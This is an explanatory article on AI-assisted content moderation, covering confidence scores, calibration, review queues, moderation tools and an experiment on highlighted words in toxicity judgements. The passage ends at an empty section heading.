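# Free-text explanations and confidence displays in AI-assisted content moderation

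## How human review with AI assistance works

Content moderation means checking posts on an online platform against its rules, then leaving them up, restricting them or removing them. On large platforms, software does most of this work. TikTok reported that in the second half of 2025 its automated systems in the EU acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, according to Social Media Today. Human moderators handle much of what the software cannot settle. For each post, the software can show them a confidence score (the system's estimate of how likely its verdict is to be right), the text of the relevant rule, highlighted words, or a written explanation. A small number of experiments, most from 2020 to 2024, tested whether such displays help. Several used paid crowdworkers in the role of moderators, and companies have since replaced most of the models involved.

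### From upload to decision

Suppose a woman posts a video of herself moving house, and a stranger comments that one of the boys should carry the box because "It's too heavy for you". *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) used a similar remark as a test post in an experiment on written explanations. On a real platform, a classifier (a model trained on posts that people have labelled) would first score how likely the comment is to break a rule.

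The score determines where the comment goes. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) described a system in which software could remove a post if a violation was nearly certain, while less certain cases were queued for a review team. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), a study with professional moderators at Snapchat, describes the same split and adds two other ways for a post to reach a person: a user's report and an author's appeal. These routes matter because a classifier can give a wrong answer a high confidence score. The comment about the box contains no offensive word, so the classifier may well pass it, and then no moderator sees it unless somebody reports it. A harmless post that the software removed by mistake reaches a moderator only if its author appeals.

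The review queue contains uncertain, reported and appealed posts. According to Meta's January 2022 page *How technology helps prioritize review*, automation routes posts to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. A ranking then sets the order of review. In November 2024, Meta listed three ranking factors: how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to violate the rules. Severity and likelihood are separate. For example, a possible death threat in ambiguous slang is very severe if it is real, but the system may have low confidence that it is one. The moderator reads the post, compares it with the policy and gives a verdict, which Meta also uses to train its models.

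This sorting leaves moderators with a harder mix of posts than the platform has as a whole. A hypothetical platform might have 10,000 posts, of which 9,900 are clear cases and 100 are unclear. A model that judges 99% of the clear posts and 60% of the unclear ones correctly is right on 9,861 posts, or 98.6%. If the platform sends only the 100 unclear posts to moderators, the same model gives them the right advice 60% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the advice moderators get. TikTok's statement that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions proved correct has the same limit, since it covers only the actions the software took alone. It excludes the posts the software sent to people and the violations it missed.

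Some of the cases in the queue are easy. Meta wrote that its reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, many of them about trivial or plainly harmless posts, and that its software now settles some reports without a reviewer. Platforms also change their thresholds for acting on a post. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's January 2025 announcement that Meta's filters would need much higher confidence before they removed anything, and that the company would wait for a user report before acting on less severe violations. Under that policy, Meta would wait for a user to report the comment about the box even if the classifier had caught it.

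More recently, large language models (models that learn from very large amounts of text and can also write it) have begun to take over some of the reviewing. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that newer AI systems would take on work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, and that it would rely less on outside vendors. People would still make the most nuanced and high-stakes decisions, including the final ones on appeals against disabled accounts. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times, language models have taken over roughly half of human review requests, and Meta plans to pass 90% for some types of content. Meta says that its models make 13% fewer errors than people, but an employee told the newspaper that the models still remove harmless posts. If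 the plan holds, moderators will have fewer posts to judge, and a larger share of those will be difficult.

### Subtle toxicity and the posts that only look toxic

Subtle toxicity is demeaning content that a post implies without using slurs or threats. The comment about the box is a mild example. It is worded politely and could even pass for concern, but it insults by assuming that a woman cannot lift things. Harmless posts can also look toxic because they swear or name a minority. One of the test posts in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues complains about rain in autumn, in capitals and with a lot of swearing, but demeans nobody.

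Moderators make errors on these posts when they rely on two mental shortcuts: assuming that a post without a slur is harmless, which lets the comment about the box through, and assuming that a swear word makes a post toxic, which takes down the complaint about the rain. Zhang and colleagues connect such shortcuts with the growing pressure on moderators and with the distinction psychologists draw between fast, automatic judgement and slow, deliberate reasoning. A moderator can spot a swear word at a glance, but finding an implication requires working out whom the post is about, what it assumes about them, and whether the rules forbid that. The professionals in the study by Calabrese and colleagues spent an average of about 18 seconds on a post, so a moderator who stops after a glance saves much of that time.

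On the platform as a whole these shortcuts probably work well, because most posts without slurs are harmless. They work less well in the queue, because the software has already dealt with many of the posts that can be judged by their wording. The software also relies on wording. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), cites 2022 work in which toxicity classifiers commonly flagged harmless statements about minorities and missed implied harm, and a 2025 study that found the same two errors in large language models. A person and a model can thus make the same mistake about the same post, and in that case the model's advice only confirms the person's first impression.

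### The policy as answer key

To measure whether a display improves decisions, researchers need to know which decisions are right. Some researchers treat hate speech as subjective and study how readers differ. Calabrese and colleagues argue that this approach does not suit moderation, because a platform has to reach a single decision on each post. They assume that each post has a correct answer, or ground truth, which a written policy determines.

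Zhang and colleagues took the same approach, with four levels. "Allow" is for posts that offend nobody. "Lenient" covers anger and swearing without prejudice. "Moderate" covers prejudice, stereotypes and generalisations about minorities that stop short of calling for violence or hate. "Block" is for hate speech and encouragement of violence. So the complaint about the rain is "Lenient" and the comment about the box is "Moderate". For the accuracy score, the researchers merged the first two levels into "non-toxic" and the last two into "toxic", so a participant who blocked the comment about the box would have scored the same as one who chose a warning ("Moderate").

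A written policy reduces disagreement but does not remove it. Kath and colleagues cite a 2022 dataset of mostly implicit statements whose annotators agreed only moderately about what was harmful. Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult posts that at least two of them thought had an unambiguous label, but some answers in their key are still doubtful. The key labels a joke about people in Alabama dating their relatives as toxic and a joke about the crucifixion as non-toxic. The definition of Moderate mentions minorities, so it is not obvious that the first joke falls under it, and many readers would object to the second. Politically liberal participants also matched the key more often than conservative ones. They may have noticed more, or the key may have been closer to their own views, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

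Calabrese and colleagues point out a different weakness in their Snapchat study. It scored professional moderators' verdicts against labels from crowdworkers, but platforms treat the professionals' verdicts as the standard, so some of the professionals' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

Disputes outside the laboratory support the same conclusion. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that hears complaints about platforms' decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act and checks those decisions against the platforms' own rules. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. Its reviewers examined 1,433 posts that platforms had left up after a report of hate speech, and disagreed with the platform on 70% of them. They also disagreed on 45% of the 77 posts they examined that platforms had removed as hate speech. Across all kinds of content, platforms reversed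 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These rates show how often a second review of a contested decision reaches a different verdict. They don't describe ordinary moderation, because people mostly contest decisions that they think are wrong.

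Higher accuracy in an experiment therefore means closer agreement with whoever decided the correct answers. The difference between agreeing with them and being right hardly matters for an open threat, but it matters a good deal for subtle posts, particularly when the same researchers check the labels and write the explanations, as Zhang and colleagues did for one group of participants. Participants who read such an explanation may notice something they had overlooked, or they may only learn what the researchers think.

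### Four possible benefits

A display could help in four ways, and a gain in one may come at the expense of another.

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the answer key. Speed is usually measured as the number of seconds from when a post appears to when the moderator moves on. An explanation may raise accuracy but slow people down, because they have to read it and think about it. Zhang and colleagues consider some extra time acceptable in high-stakes work. Calabrese and colleagues expected no gain in accuracy from professionals who were already highly accurate, and looked for a gain in speed.

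Consistency means that different moderators give the same verdict on the same post, or that one moderator gives it the same verdict at different times. This matters to users who compare their treatment with other people's. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because moderators who all follow the same bad advice will reach the same wrong verdict.

Strain on reviewers includes both the mental effort of applying a long and changing policy to an awkward case and the distress of reading and watching disturbing material. An explanation that spells out an insult might reduce the effort but leave the distress unchanged or even increase it, so a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt cannot replace a measure of distress.

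### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Even when an AI tool is usually right, reviewers can rely on its advice too much or too little. Over-reliance means that a reviewer follows wrong advice and does worse than they would have done unaided. Under-reliance means that a reviewer gets a case wrong even though the advice was right. Average accuracy can hide both problems.

| Post | Right verdict | Moderator alone | Tool's advice | Moderator with advice | Effect |
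|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Slur against a neighbour | remove | remove | remove | remove | none |
| 2. Open threat | remove | remove | remove | remove | none |
| 3. Rude film review | keep | keep | keep | keep | none |
| 4. Angry post about a referee | keep | keep | keep | keep | none |
| 5. News item about a minority | keep | keep | keep | keep | none |
| 6. "It's too heavy for you" | remove | keep | remove | remove | advice helps |
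| 7. Swearing about the rain | keep | remove | keep | keep | advice helps |
| 8. Sneering praise for an immigrant's accent | remove | keep | remove | keep | under-reliance |
| 9. Veiled joke about a religion's followers | remove | remove | keep | keep | over-reliance |
| 10. Victim quotes a slur to condemn it | keep | keep | remove | remove | over-reliance |

The moderator gets seven of the ten posts right both alone and with the tool, so a study that reported only the average would find no effect. But four verdicts changed. With the tool's advice, the moderator went from wrong to right on posts 6 and 7 and from right to wrong on posts 9 and 10. On post 8, the moderator ignored good advice. The tool alone is right on eight posts, so this moderator would have done better by always following it. Either the tool or the moderator alone is right about every post, so someone who always knew which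 to trust would score ten.

Over-reliance is the harder of the two to measure, because it depends on what the same person would have decided without help. Someone who receives wrong advice but would have been wrong anyway does not count as over-reliant. In many experiments, researchers show advice to one group and not to another. They can then check whether the group that saw the advice did worse on the posts where the advice was wrong. Zhang and colleagues report a post on which this happened.

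The average also depends on how often the tool is right. Call that share *r*. Let *g* be the share of posts with right advice on which the advice turns a wrong verdict into a right one, and *h* the share of posts with wrong advice on which it turns a right verdict into a wrong one. If advice never has the opposite effect, then

change in accuracy = *r* × *g* − (1 − *r*) × *h*

In the table, *r* is 0.8, *g* is 2 out of 8 and *h* is 2 out of 2, so the net gain is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0. If people behaved the same way with a tool that is right 90% of the time, they would gain 12.5 percentage points. With a tool that is right 60% of the time, as on the unclear posts of the invented platform above, they would lose 25 points. An old experiment with a weak model can therefore have a disappointing average result and still provide useful evidence about how people treat right and wrong advice. Applying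 the same *g* and *h* to a newer model is riskier, since people may follow a tool more readily once they have seen it do well.

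## What moderation tools show the moderator

In the ten-post example above, a moderator who always knew whether to trust the tool would have got every post right. A confidence score is meant to help moderators judge this. How well it does so depends partly on how the software produces it, and two tools that both show "90%" may produce that figure in very different ways.

### How software produces a confidence score

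A conventional classifier gives each post a raw score, *z*, which can be any number and is higher the more the post resembles those that people labelled as violations. The logistic function, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), converts this score into the probability that the post breaks the rules. Raw scores of 0, 0.85 and 3 become probabilities of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.95. The confidence score is the probability that the software's verdict is correct, so if the probability of a violation is 8%, the verdict is "no violation" and the confidence score is 92%.

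The number also depends on how many categories the classifier has. *ToxVis* (Gunturi, Ding and Rho, 2023) describes a prototype that sorts posts into explicit hate, implicit hate and neither, and shows the predicted category with a confidence score. Suppose such a tool gives a post 55% for implicit hate, 5% for explicit hate and 40% for neither. The screen would show "implicit, 55%", although the estimated chance that the post is hateful, adding both hate categories, is 60%.

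Large language models produce probabilities too, because they write by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta used these probabilities for moderation. Their prompt combines an instruction, the policy and the post. The model writes its reasoning and then a label, and the software reads the probability of the label "violation".

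This probability measures how firmly the label follows from the reasoning, but a moderator would want to know how likely the reasoning is to be right. If the reasoning ends with "so the comment breaks the rule", the label "violation" is almost certain to follow, and its probability will be close to 1 even if the reasoning was poor. Liu and colleagues found that the scores of reasoning models clustered near 0 and 1 for this reason.

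One remedy is to have the model reason about the same post several times, with some randomness, and to average the results:

P(violation | prompt) = Σ P(violation | reasoning, prompt) × P(reasoning | prompt)

The sum covers every line of reasoning the model might write, which is too many to compute, so the software estimates it from a sample. If five runs give "violation" probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.02, the average is 0.79. A simpler method counts votes, which gives four out of five, or 80%.

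Liu and colleagues tested the averaging by measuring recall at 90% precision, which is the share of all violations a model catches when its threshold is strict enough for 90% of the posts it flags to be real violations. On one of their three tasks, averaging four runs raised this share by 5 percentage points, and adding more runs did not raise it further. On another task, the share rose from 5% to 59% with a different method, in which the model gave a first decision, answered specific sub-questions about the post and then gave a final decision.

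A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. The researchers also ran Qwen3 8B, a small open model, six times on each of 677 posts before training it for the task. Its answers differed on 61 posts. On another 76, all six answers were the same and wrong, so a confidence score based on agreement would have shown 100% for each of those mistakes. The published counts add up to slightly more than 677, so the proportions are approximate.

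A model's output can also include a confidence rating in words. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which covers a model that applies a platform's written policy, has a sample answer with the entry "confidence": "high" and no percentage. The model generates this word as part of its answer, and the word does not measure the label's probability or agreement between runs.

### Calibration

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, about 70% of the verdicts given at 70% confidence should be correct. To check this, a platform needs a set of posts whose correct verdicts it already knows. The table shows an invented example of such a check, with 1,000 posts grouped by the probability of a violation that the software gave them.

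| Probability of a violation | Posts | Violations if calibrated | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 60 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| 70% | 150 | 105 | 90 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 370 | 370 |

This software is overconfident. Of the 100 posts it gave a 90% chance of being violations, only 75 were. Of the 400 it gave a 10% chance, 60 were violations, where there should have been 40. A 10% chance of a violation means 90% confidence that there is none, so the two groups together make up 500 verdicts at 90% confidence, of which 415, or 83%, were right. The total number of violations doesn't reveal the problem, because the software predicted 370 and there were 370.

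Good calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. Software that gave all of these posts a probability of 37% would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help a moderator tell one post from another. Correct ordering doesn't make the percentages accurate either, since halving every score would ruin the calibration and leave the order unchanged. Liu and colleagues describe their improved scores as better calibrated, but the gains they report are in measures that depend only on the order of the posts. Their charts also show fewer scores at the extremes, which makes it easier to set a threshold but isn't evidence that a score of 70% is right 70% of the time.

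A score that is well calibrated on all posts may be badly calibrated on those that reach a moderator. Suppose that 10% of all posts with a score of 10% are violations. Among those that users have reported, the share is probably higher, since a user noticed something that the software may have missed. A moderator who sees "10%" beside a reported post is therefore probably seeing too low a figure.

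### From score to queue

A threshold is the score at which the software takes some action. Using the calibrated column in the table, a platform might remove every post scored 90%, send those scored 30% to 70% to moderators and leave the rest up. It would then remove 100 posts, 10 of them wrongly, queue 500 and leave up 400, including 40 violations. If 500 posts are too many for its staff, the platform can start the queue at 50%, which shrinks the queue to 300 posts but leaves up 100 violations. With the overconfident software and the same thresholds, the platform would wrongly remove 25 posts and leave up 130 violations.

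Liu and colleagues use a separate set of labelled posts to choose a threshold that meets a target for precision or recall, or that reflects how harmful each kind of error is. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the software flags. In the calibrated column, a threshold of 90% gives a precision of 90% but catches 90 of the 370 violations, a recall of 24%. Lowering the threshold to 70% raises recall to 53% and cuts precision to 78%. A platform that removes posts automatically will usually want high precision. It can accept much lower precision for a review queue, since a person will check each post.

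Thresholds can also go out of date. Kath and colleagues cite 2023 work showing that scores from Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw, changed enough over time to alter how language models ranked on toxicity. A platform that kept its threshold at 0.7 through such a change would have sent its moderators a different selection of posts without deciding to.

### Severity is a different number

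A post can be severe even if the probability that it is harmful is low, as with the possible death threat in slang. Google warns developers in its documentation on safety ratings for AI-generated content that the probability "does not indicate the severity of harm". Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* compares separate probability and severity scores, and Google Cloud's *SafetySetting* lets developers block content on probability alone or on both. These filters check the answers of AI models rather than users' posts.

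Moderation tools can blur the distinction between severity and confidence by calling both a "score". Hive's moderation software rates text from 0 (benign) to 3 (most severe), and its documentation uses "You are the worst person I have ever met" as an example of bullying at level 2. The software could assign that rating with very high confidence. A moderator who read "2 out of 3" as "fairly likely to be bullying" would be mistaking severity for confidence.

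Showing only a combination of the two numbers creates a different problem, because it hides differences in what the moderator has to do. If a tool multiplies probability by severity, a mild insult (severity 1) with a probability of 0.9 and a possible threat (severity 3) with a probability of 0.3 both get 0.9. Giving them the same place in the queue may be reasonable, but the moderator has to decide quickly whether the insult is bad enough to break the rules and, for the possible threat, find out what its author meant.

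### Ways of displaying the score

The simplest display is a number such as 73%. It makes posts easy to compare but may imply more precision than the software has. If a tool is off by 15 points at the top of its scale, like the invented one above, a moderator has no reason to treat 73% and 71% differently. Google Cloud rounds its probability scores to one decimal place, which removes some of the false precision.

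Bands replace the number with a word, such as "negligible" in Google's ratings. Words are quick to read, but a boundary at 70% makes posts at 69% and 71% look further apart than they are. Each word also needs a definition, since "high" might mean above 70% in one tool and above 95% in another.

Colour is even quicker to read, but easier to misread. ToxVis colours a word green if it pushed the classifier towards its verdict and blue if it pushed the other way. When the verdict is "explicit hate", the most hateful words are therefore likely to be green, which many people associate with safety. The prototype ran on models that companies have since replaced, including RoBERTa and GPT-3, but the colours would cause the same problem with a newer model. Gunturi and colleagues report no test with users.

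A tool can also use the score without displaying it. If it sorts the queue by the likelihood of a violation, moderators who know this can infer that the posts at the top probably break the rules, which may influence their verdicts. In a queue like Meta's, which ranks posts by other factors as well, a high position is weaker evidence of a violation.

Hiding the score and keeping it out of the sort order makes the moderator's verdict more independent of the software's. This helps when a platform uses the verdicts to train or check its models, because a moderator who simply follows the score feeds the model's own output back to it. But moderators also lose the warning that a low score would give them. A later section covers fact-checking experiments that tested how people use confidence scores.

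### Tools in current use

Hive offers written explanations as well as scores. *Model Explainability With Text Moderation* (2024) reports that customers had asked for them, particularly for text in foreign languages, and that Hive's Moderation Dashboard now includes them. Hive's *Text Moderation Explanations* lists three inputs to the explanation model: a text of at most 1,024 characters, its class (sexual, bullying, hate or violence) and the severity that the scoring model has already assigned. The model returns an explanation of why the post received that severity.

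The explanation therefore comes after the score. If the scoring model wrongly rates a harmless post 3, the explanation model generates reasons for the 3. It doesn't receive the platform's own rules or the conversation around the post. An explanation of "It's too heavy for you" couldn't draw on the video of a woman moving house or cite the rule that the comment breaks. Hive claims that moderators can "quickly interpret results" with the explanations, but its announcement contains no measurements of speed or accuracy.

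With gpt-oss-safeguard, the platform puts its own policy into the prompt and can change the rules without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) presented it as a research preview with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The model reasons in a separate channel, then answers in the format the platform requests. The answer can be just a 0 or 1, or it can include the numbers of the rules involved, a confidence word and a short rationale. In OpenAI's sample, the rationale is that the content "compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing".

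gpt-oss-safeguard has no built-in review screen, so each platform decides what its moderators see. OpenAI advises platforms to have the model decide first and then justify the decision in one or two sentences or a few bullet points. A moderator who sees only this rationale may miss doubts that came up in the model's longer reasoning. OpenAI claims that the model can reduce the cognitive load on moderators and increase trust in automated decisions, but gives no evidence alongside the claim.

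OpenAI acknowledges in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform the model, which can also be slow and expensive to run. OpenAI itself uses small classifiers to pick out the relevant content first. A platform that did the same might get its confidence score from the small classifier and its explanation from the large model, and the two could disagree about the post.

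Coop is a review console, the software moderators use to read posts and enter decisions. ROOST, which develops open-source safety tools, publishes Coop, and Bluesky uses it, according to Off Protocol's *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*. A platform sets rules that check each post against signals, which can come from outside services such as OpenAI's and Google's, according to ROOST's *User Guide*. The rules then trigger an action or send the post to a queue.

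ROOST's *Coop User Guide* describes a review screen that shows the post, who reported it and why, the number of reports, and the author's account and other content. Moderators can also open the policy. The description mentions no model score, although platforms choose which data fields reviewers see and could presumably add one. Coop presents the oldest post first. A score can thus help decide whether a post reaches a moderator even if the moderator never sees the score. The policy text is the same for every post under a rule, so the moderator still has to work out how the rule applies to a particular post. ROOST promotes the console as a way to make complex decisions quickly, but its overview gives no figures to support this claim.

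Liu and colleagues trained a model at Meta that produces reasoning, a label and a probability for each post. Their paper is about automatic classification and doesn't describe what a reviewer sees. Kath and colleagues discuss language models that condense long comment threads and video transcripts for reviewers. They also describe LLM-Mod, a research system that was good at identifying the problematic part of a post but inconsistent in its final verdicts. That pattern is a reason to design displays that point to the passage and the relevant rule and leave the verdict to the moderator.

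According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. After that date, nobody will be able to get new scores from Perspective, so it will be impossible to repeat exactly an experiment that relied on live scores. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from the closure for researchers who rely on such services to measure toxicity.

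### What EU law requires for complaints

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from deciding users' complaints about moderation by automated means alone. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise these decisions, but the article does not specify what the staff must see. They might see the full post and the user's argument, or mainly a score and a model's account of the case.

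Kath and colleagues describe proposals in which a conversational system records the user's objections and summarises them for the reviewer. This would save the reviewer time. But if a user explains that she quoted a slur to condemn it, and the system reports only that she disputes the removal, even a qualified reviewer could uphold the mistaken removal.

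## Highlighted words and a displayed prediction, tested on Wikipedia comments

Highlights mark the words in a post that drove the software's verdict. A moderator can read a few coloured words faster than a written reason, and producing them doesn't require a language model. *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) tested whether highlights help people notice when the software is wrong, using crowdworkers and a model from 2018. It is an early test of the kind of display that free-text explanations were later meant to improve on. Highlights did not make participants more accurate, but did change the kind of mistake they made.

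### How the model selects the words

The highlights came from a model that Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) had described in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*. One neural network, the selector, chooses which words of a comment to keep. A second, the predictor, scores the comment's toxicity from 0 to 1 using only those words. The highlights therefore show which words the score was based on, whereas many other methods estimate this afterwards.

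Training adjusts the selector to keep this cost low:

cost = (prediction error)² + λ₁ × (words marked) + λ₁λ₂ × (breaks) + λ₃ × (leftover signal)²

The λs are weights that the researchers chose. The second term keeps the highlights short. "Breaks" are the points where marking starts or stops, so the third term favours whole phrases over scattered words.

The last term makes the highlights complete. Suppose a comment reads "You're an idiot and your edits are garbage". Marking "idiot" might be enough for a high score, and the penalty for each marked word would keep the selector from marking "garbage", so a moderator would see only one of the two insults highlighted. The researchers added a third network that scores the words left unmarked. If that score differs from the network's score for a blank text, the loss rises, and the selector learns to mark both insults.

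The researchers also set the predictor's raw score to −2.94 for comments in which the selector marks nothing. The logistic function converts this to 0.05, so the model treats a comment without highlights as almost certainly harmless. The model would otherwise have started from about 0.5, which makes little sense for a comment without any attacking words. As a result, moderators can check the highlighted evidence when the model judges a comment toxic, but they see only an unmarked comment when it judges one harmless. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, measured this difference in a successor with the same design, built on the language model BERT. The successor kept 15% of the words in comments it judged toxic and 2% in those it judged harmless.

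The 2018 model picked out the words in open insults about as well as people did. Forty students had marked the personal attacks in a set of Wikipedia comments, and the researchers compared the model's selections with the majority's. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra words, the model scored 0.53 and the average student 0.55. The model was less reliable on sarcasm. It gave an attack score of 0.057 to a comment that called an anarchist who supports "intellectual property" "amazing", although 30% of raters had seen an attack.

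### An experiment with an unreliable model

Carton and colleagues used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages in their 2020 experiment. In August 2018, they recruited 480 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read 48 comments and guessed what share of people would find each one toxic: a small minority (under 25%), a minority (25–50%), a majority (50–75%) or a large majority (over 75%). The correct answers were based on the opinions of 108 other crowdworkers. Participants received a fixed payment plus five cents for each correct guess.

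The researchers assigned 80 participants to each of six conditions. One group saw only the comments, one saw highlights, and one saw the model's prediction, which was one of the four answers. The other three groups all saw the prediction, one with the full set of highlights, one with only the most toxic passage highlighted, and one with individual words highlighted if they appeared on a list of toxic words, regardless of context.

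In many such experiments, the model is more accurate than the participants. A display can then raise accuracy simply because people agree with the model more often, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong. Carton and colleagues ruled this out by choosing comments on which the model did badly. It chose the correct answer out of four for 86% of ordinary comments from the dataset, but for the experiment they selected equal numbers of comments that it had got right and wrong according to the dataset's existing ratings. Against the new answer key, its accuracy was even lower, at 37.5%. Participants who always copied the prediction would have done much worse than those who worked alone, so the prediction could help participants only if they could tell when it was right. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the model was "not entirely reliable".

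### Accuracy, errors and time

| Display | Correct | Same answer as model | Too low | Too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Prediction and one passage | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
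| Prediction and listed words | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |
| Model alone | 37.5% | | 39.6% | 22.9% | |

Unaided participants got 54.4% of the comments right. Those who saw both the prediction and the full highlights got 52.4% right, which is about one comment fewer out of 48. The researchers tested this difference in two steps, first adding the prediction and then the highlights, and neither step changed accuracy significantly. They had planned a sample large enough for an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect.

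Participants who saw the model's prediction chose the same answer as the model for 53.5% of the comments, compared with 43.2% for those who worked alone. The difference, about five comments out of 48, was highly significant. Seeing the prediction made participants more accurate on comments where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong. Adding highlights barely changed how often participants agreed with the model, so the highlights didn't help them choose when to follow it.

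Highlights alone raised the share of answers that underestimated a comment's toxicity from 27.6% to 35.3% and lowered the share that overestimated it from 17.9% to 13.3%. Both changes were statistically significant. Per 48 comments, that is nearly four more underestimates and about two fewer overestimates. The paper calls these errors false negatives and false positives, but they evidently include every answer that was too low or too high on the four-step scale, since the two error rates and the accuracy add up to 100% in every row of the table, apart from rounding. Not every underestimate would matter to a platform, because choosing "majority" when "large majority" was correct might not change the decision to remove a comment.

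Carton and colleagues suggest that participants focused on the highlighted words and neglected the rest of the comment, which sometimes contained the toxic part. Comments with few or no highlights probably added to the effect, because participants could decide that a highlighted word was not so bad but had nothing to question when no words were highlighted. The model judged about half of the comments non-toxic and so highlighted little or nothing in them. When participants saw highlights as well as a prediction, they agreed less often with the model's toxic verdicts and more often with its non-toxic ones.

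The clearest benefit was speed. Participants took 10.16 seconds per comment unaided and 11.87 seconds with a prediction, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Highlights brought the time back down to 9.95 seconds, which removed the delay caused by the prediction but saved hardly any time compared with no help. The evidence for the delay is fairly weak, because it was no longer significant when the researchers left out 22 participants with unusually low accuracy. The saving from highlights was still significant. The paper describes this saving as a lower cognitive burden, but the experiment measured only time, and participants could also have finished sooner by skipping the unmarked words.

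The three kinds of highlights produced no significant differences. A word list did about as well as the neural network, which suggests that a better method of choosing words would not have helped much. The comparison was weak, though, because all three versions looked nearly the same on the half of the comments that the model judged non-toxic.

### How far the results apply to moderators

An experiment on other material supports the findings about how people react to highlights. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to classify scientific abstracts and product reviews. Some workers saw passages that other people had highlighted, and the researchers varied how many highlights were useful. Highlights reduced the effort of classifying but did not improve accuracy, and poor highlights could lower accuracy.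 A weak model cannot explain why even useful highlights failed to help accuracy, because people had chosen the passages.

The Wikipedia experiment's accuracy figures are harder to apply to moderation. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that a model that is wrong on most of the comments it shows may make people unusually suspicious. The participants were also untrained and saw each comment without the surrounding conversation.

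The task also differed from moderation, because participants had to predict how many people would object to a comment, while a moderator compares a post with a written policy. Highlighting a swear word doesn't help much with that prediction, since anyone can see the word and the hard part is guessing how others will react to it. A moderator whose policy bans a particular slur might benefit more from highlights, which show immediately where it occurs, especially in a long post. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect highlights to improve moderators' accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a benefit when the rule concerns particular words.

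The researchers also did not report separate results for subtle toxicity. The case against using highlights for subtle posts is based mainly on what a highlight can express and on later studies of where models place highlights.

### Highlights and implied meaning

A highlight can only mark words that are in the post. In "It's too heavy for you", a tool could mark "too heavy" or "for you", but neither phrase is offensive, and the moderator has to infer the assumption behind them. The highlight adds nothing if she has already noticed that assumption, and doesn't explain it if she hasn't.

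Highlights work better for some subtle posts than for others. *ToxiREX* (2026), which presents a dataset on reasoning about toxic language, distinguishes posts that openly state something harmful in polite words from posts that state one thing and imply another. If a post politely states that some group is less intelligent, a tool can highlight that claim and a moderator can judge it as written.

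Even people find it hard to agree on which words carry an implied insult. For *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), three native speakers marked the shortest passages that made Persian tweets hateful. Their agreement was 0.64 for explicit hate and 0.44 for implicit hate, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the two datasets that *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) used, 6.1% and 1.8% of the toxic posts had no marked passage, either because the annotators disagreed or because no particular words made the post toxic.

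Models do much worse. Bokaei and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3, an open language model, on their tweets and compared the words it marked with the annotators' choices. It scored 58 out of 100 on explicit hate and 14 on implicit hate. In 80% of its errors on implicit hate, it marked nothing. In one tweet, the writer asked clerics "what colour rope do you prefer", an allusion to hanging, and the model classified it as not hateful. A moderator using such a tool would have seen the tweet unmarked, just like a harmless one. Even if the tool had highlighted "what colour rope", she would have needed to know the allusion.

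Llama 3 is an old model, and it had few examples of implicit hate to learn from because only about 7% of the hateful tweets were implicit. The newer GPT-5 detected more of the implicit hate but also flagged harmless figures of speech, and the researchers did not report how well it located the words. Training can bring the words a model gives weight to closer to those that people mark. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), such training raised the correlation between the two from −0.084 to 0.649 for an English-language model. The highlights then look more like a person's, but the moderator must still work out what the words imply.

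### What highlights mark when the classifier is wrong

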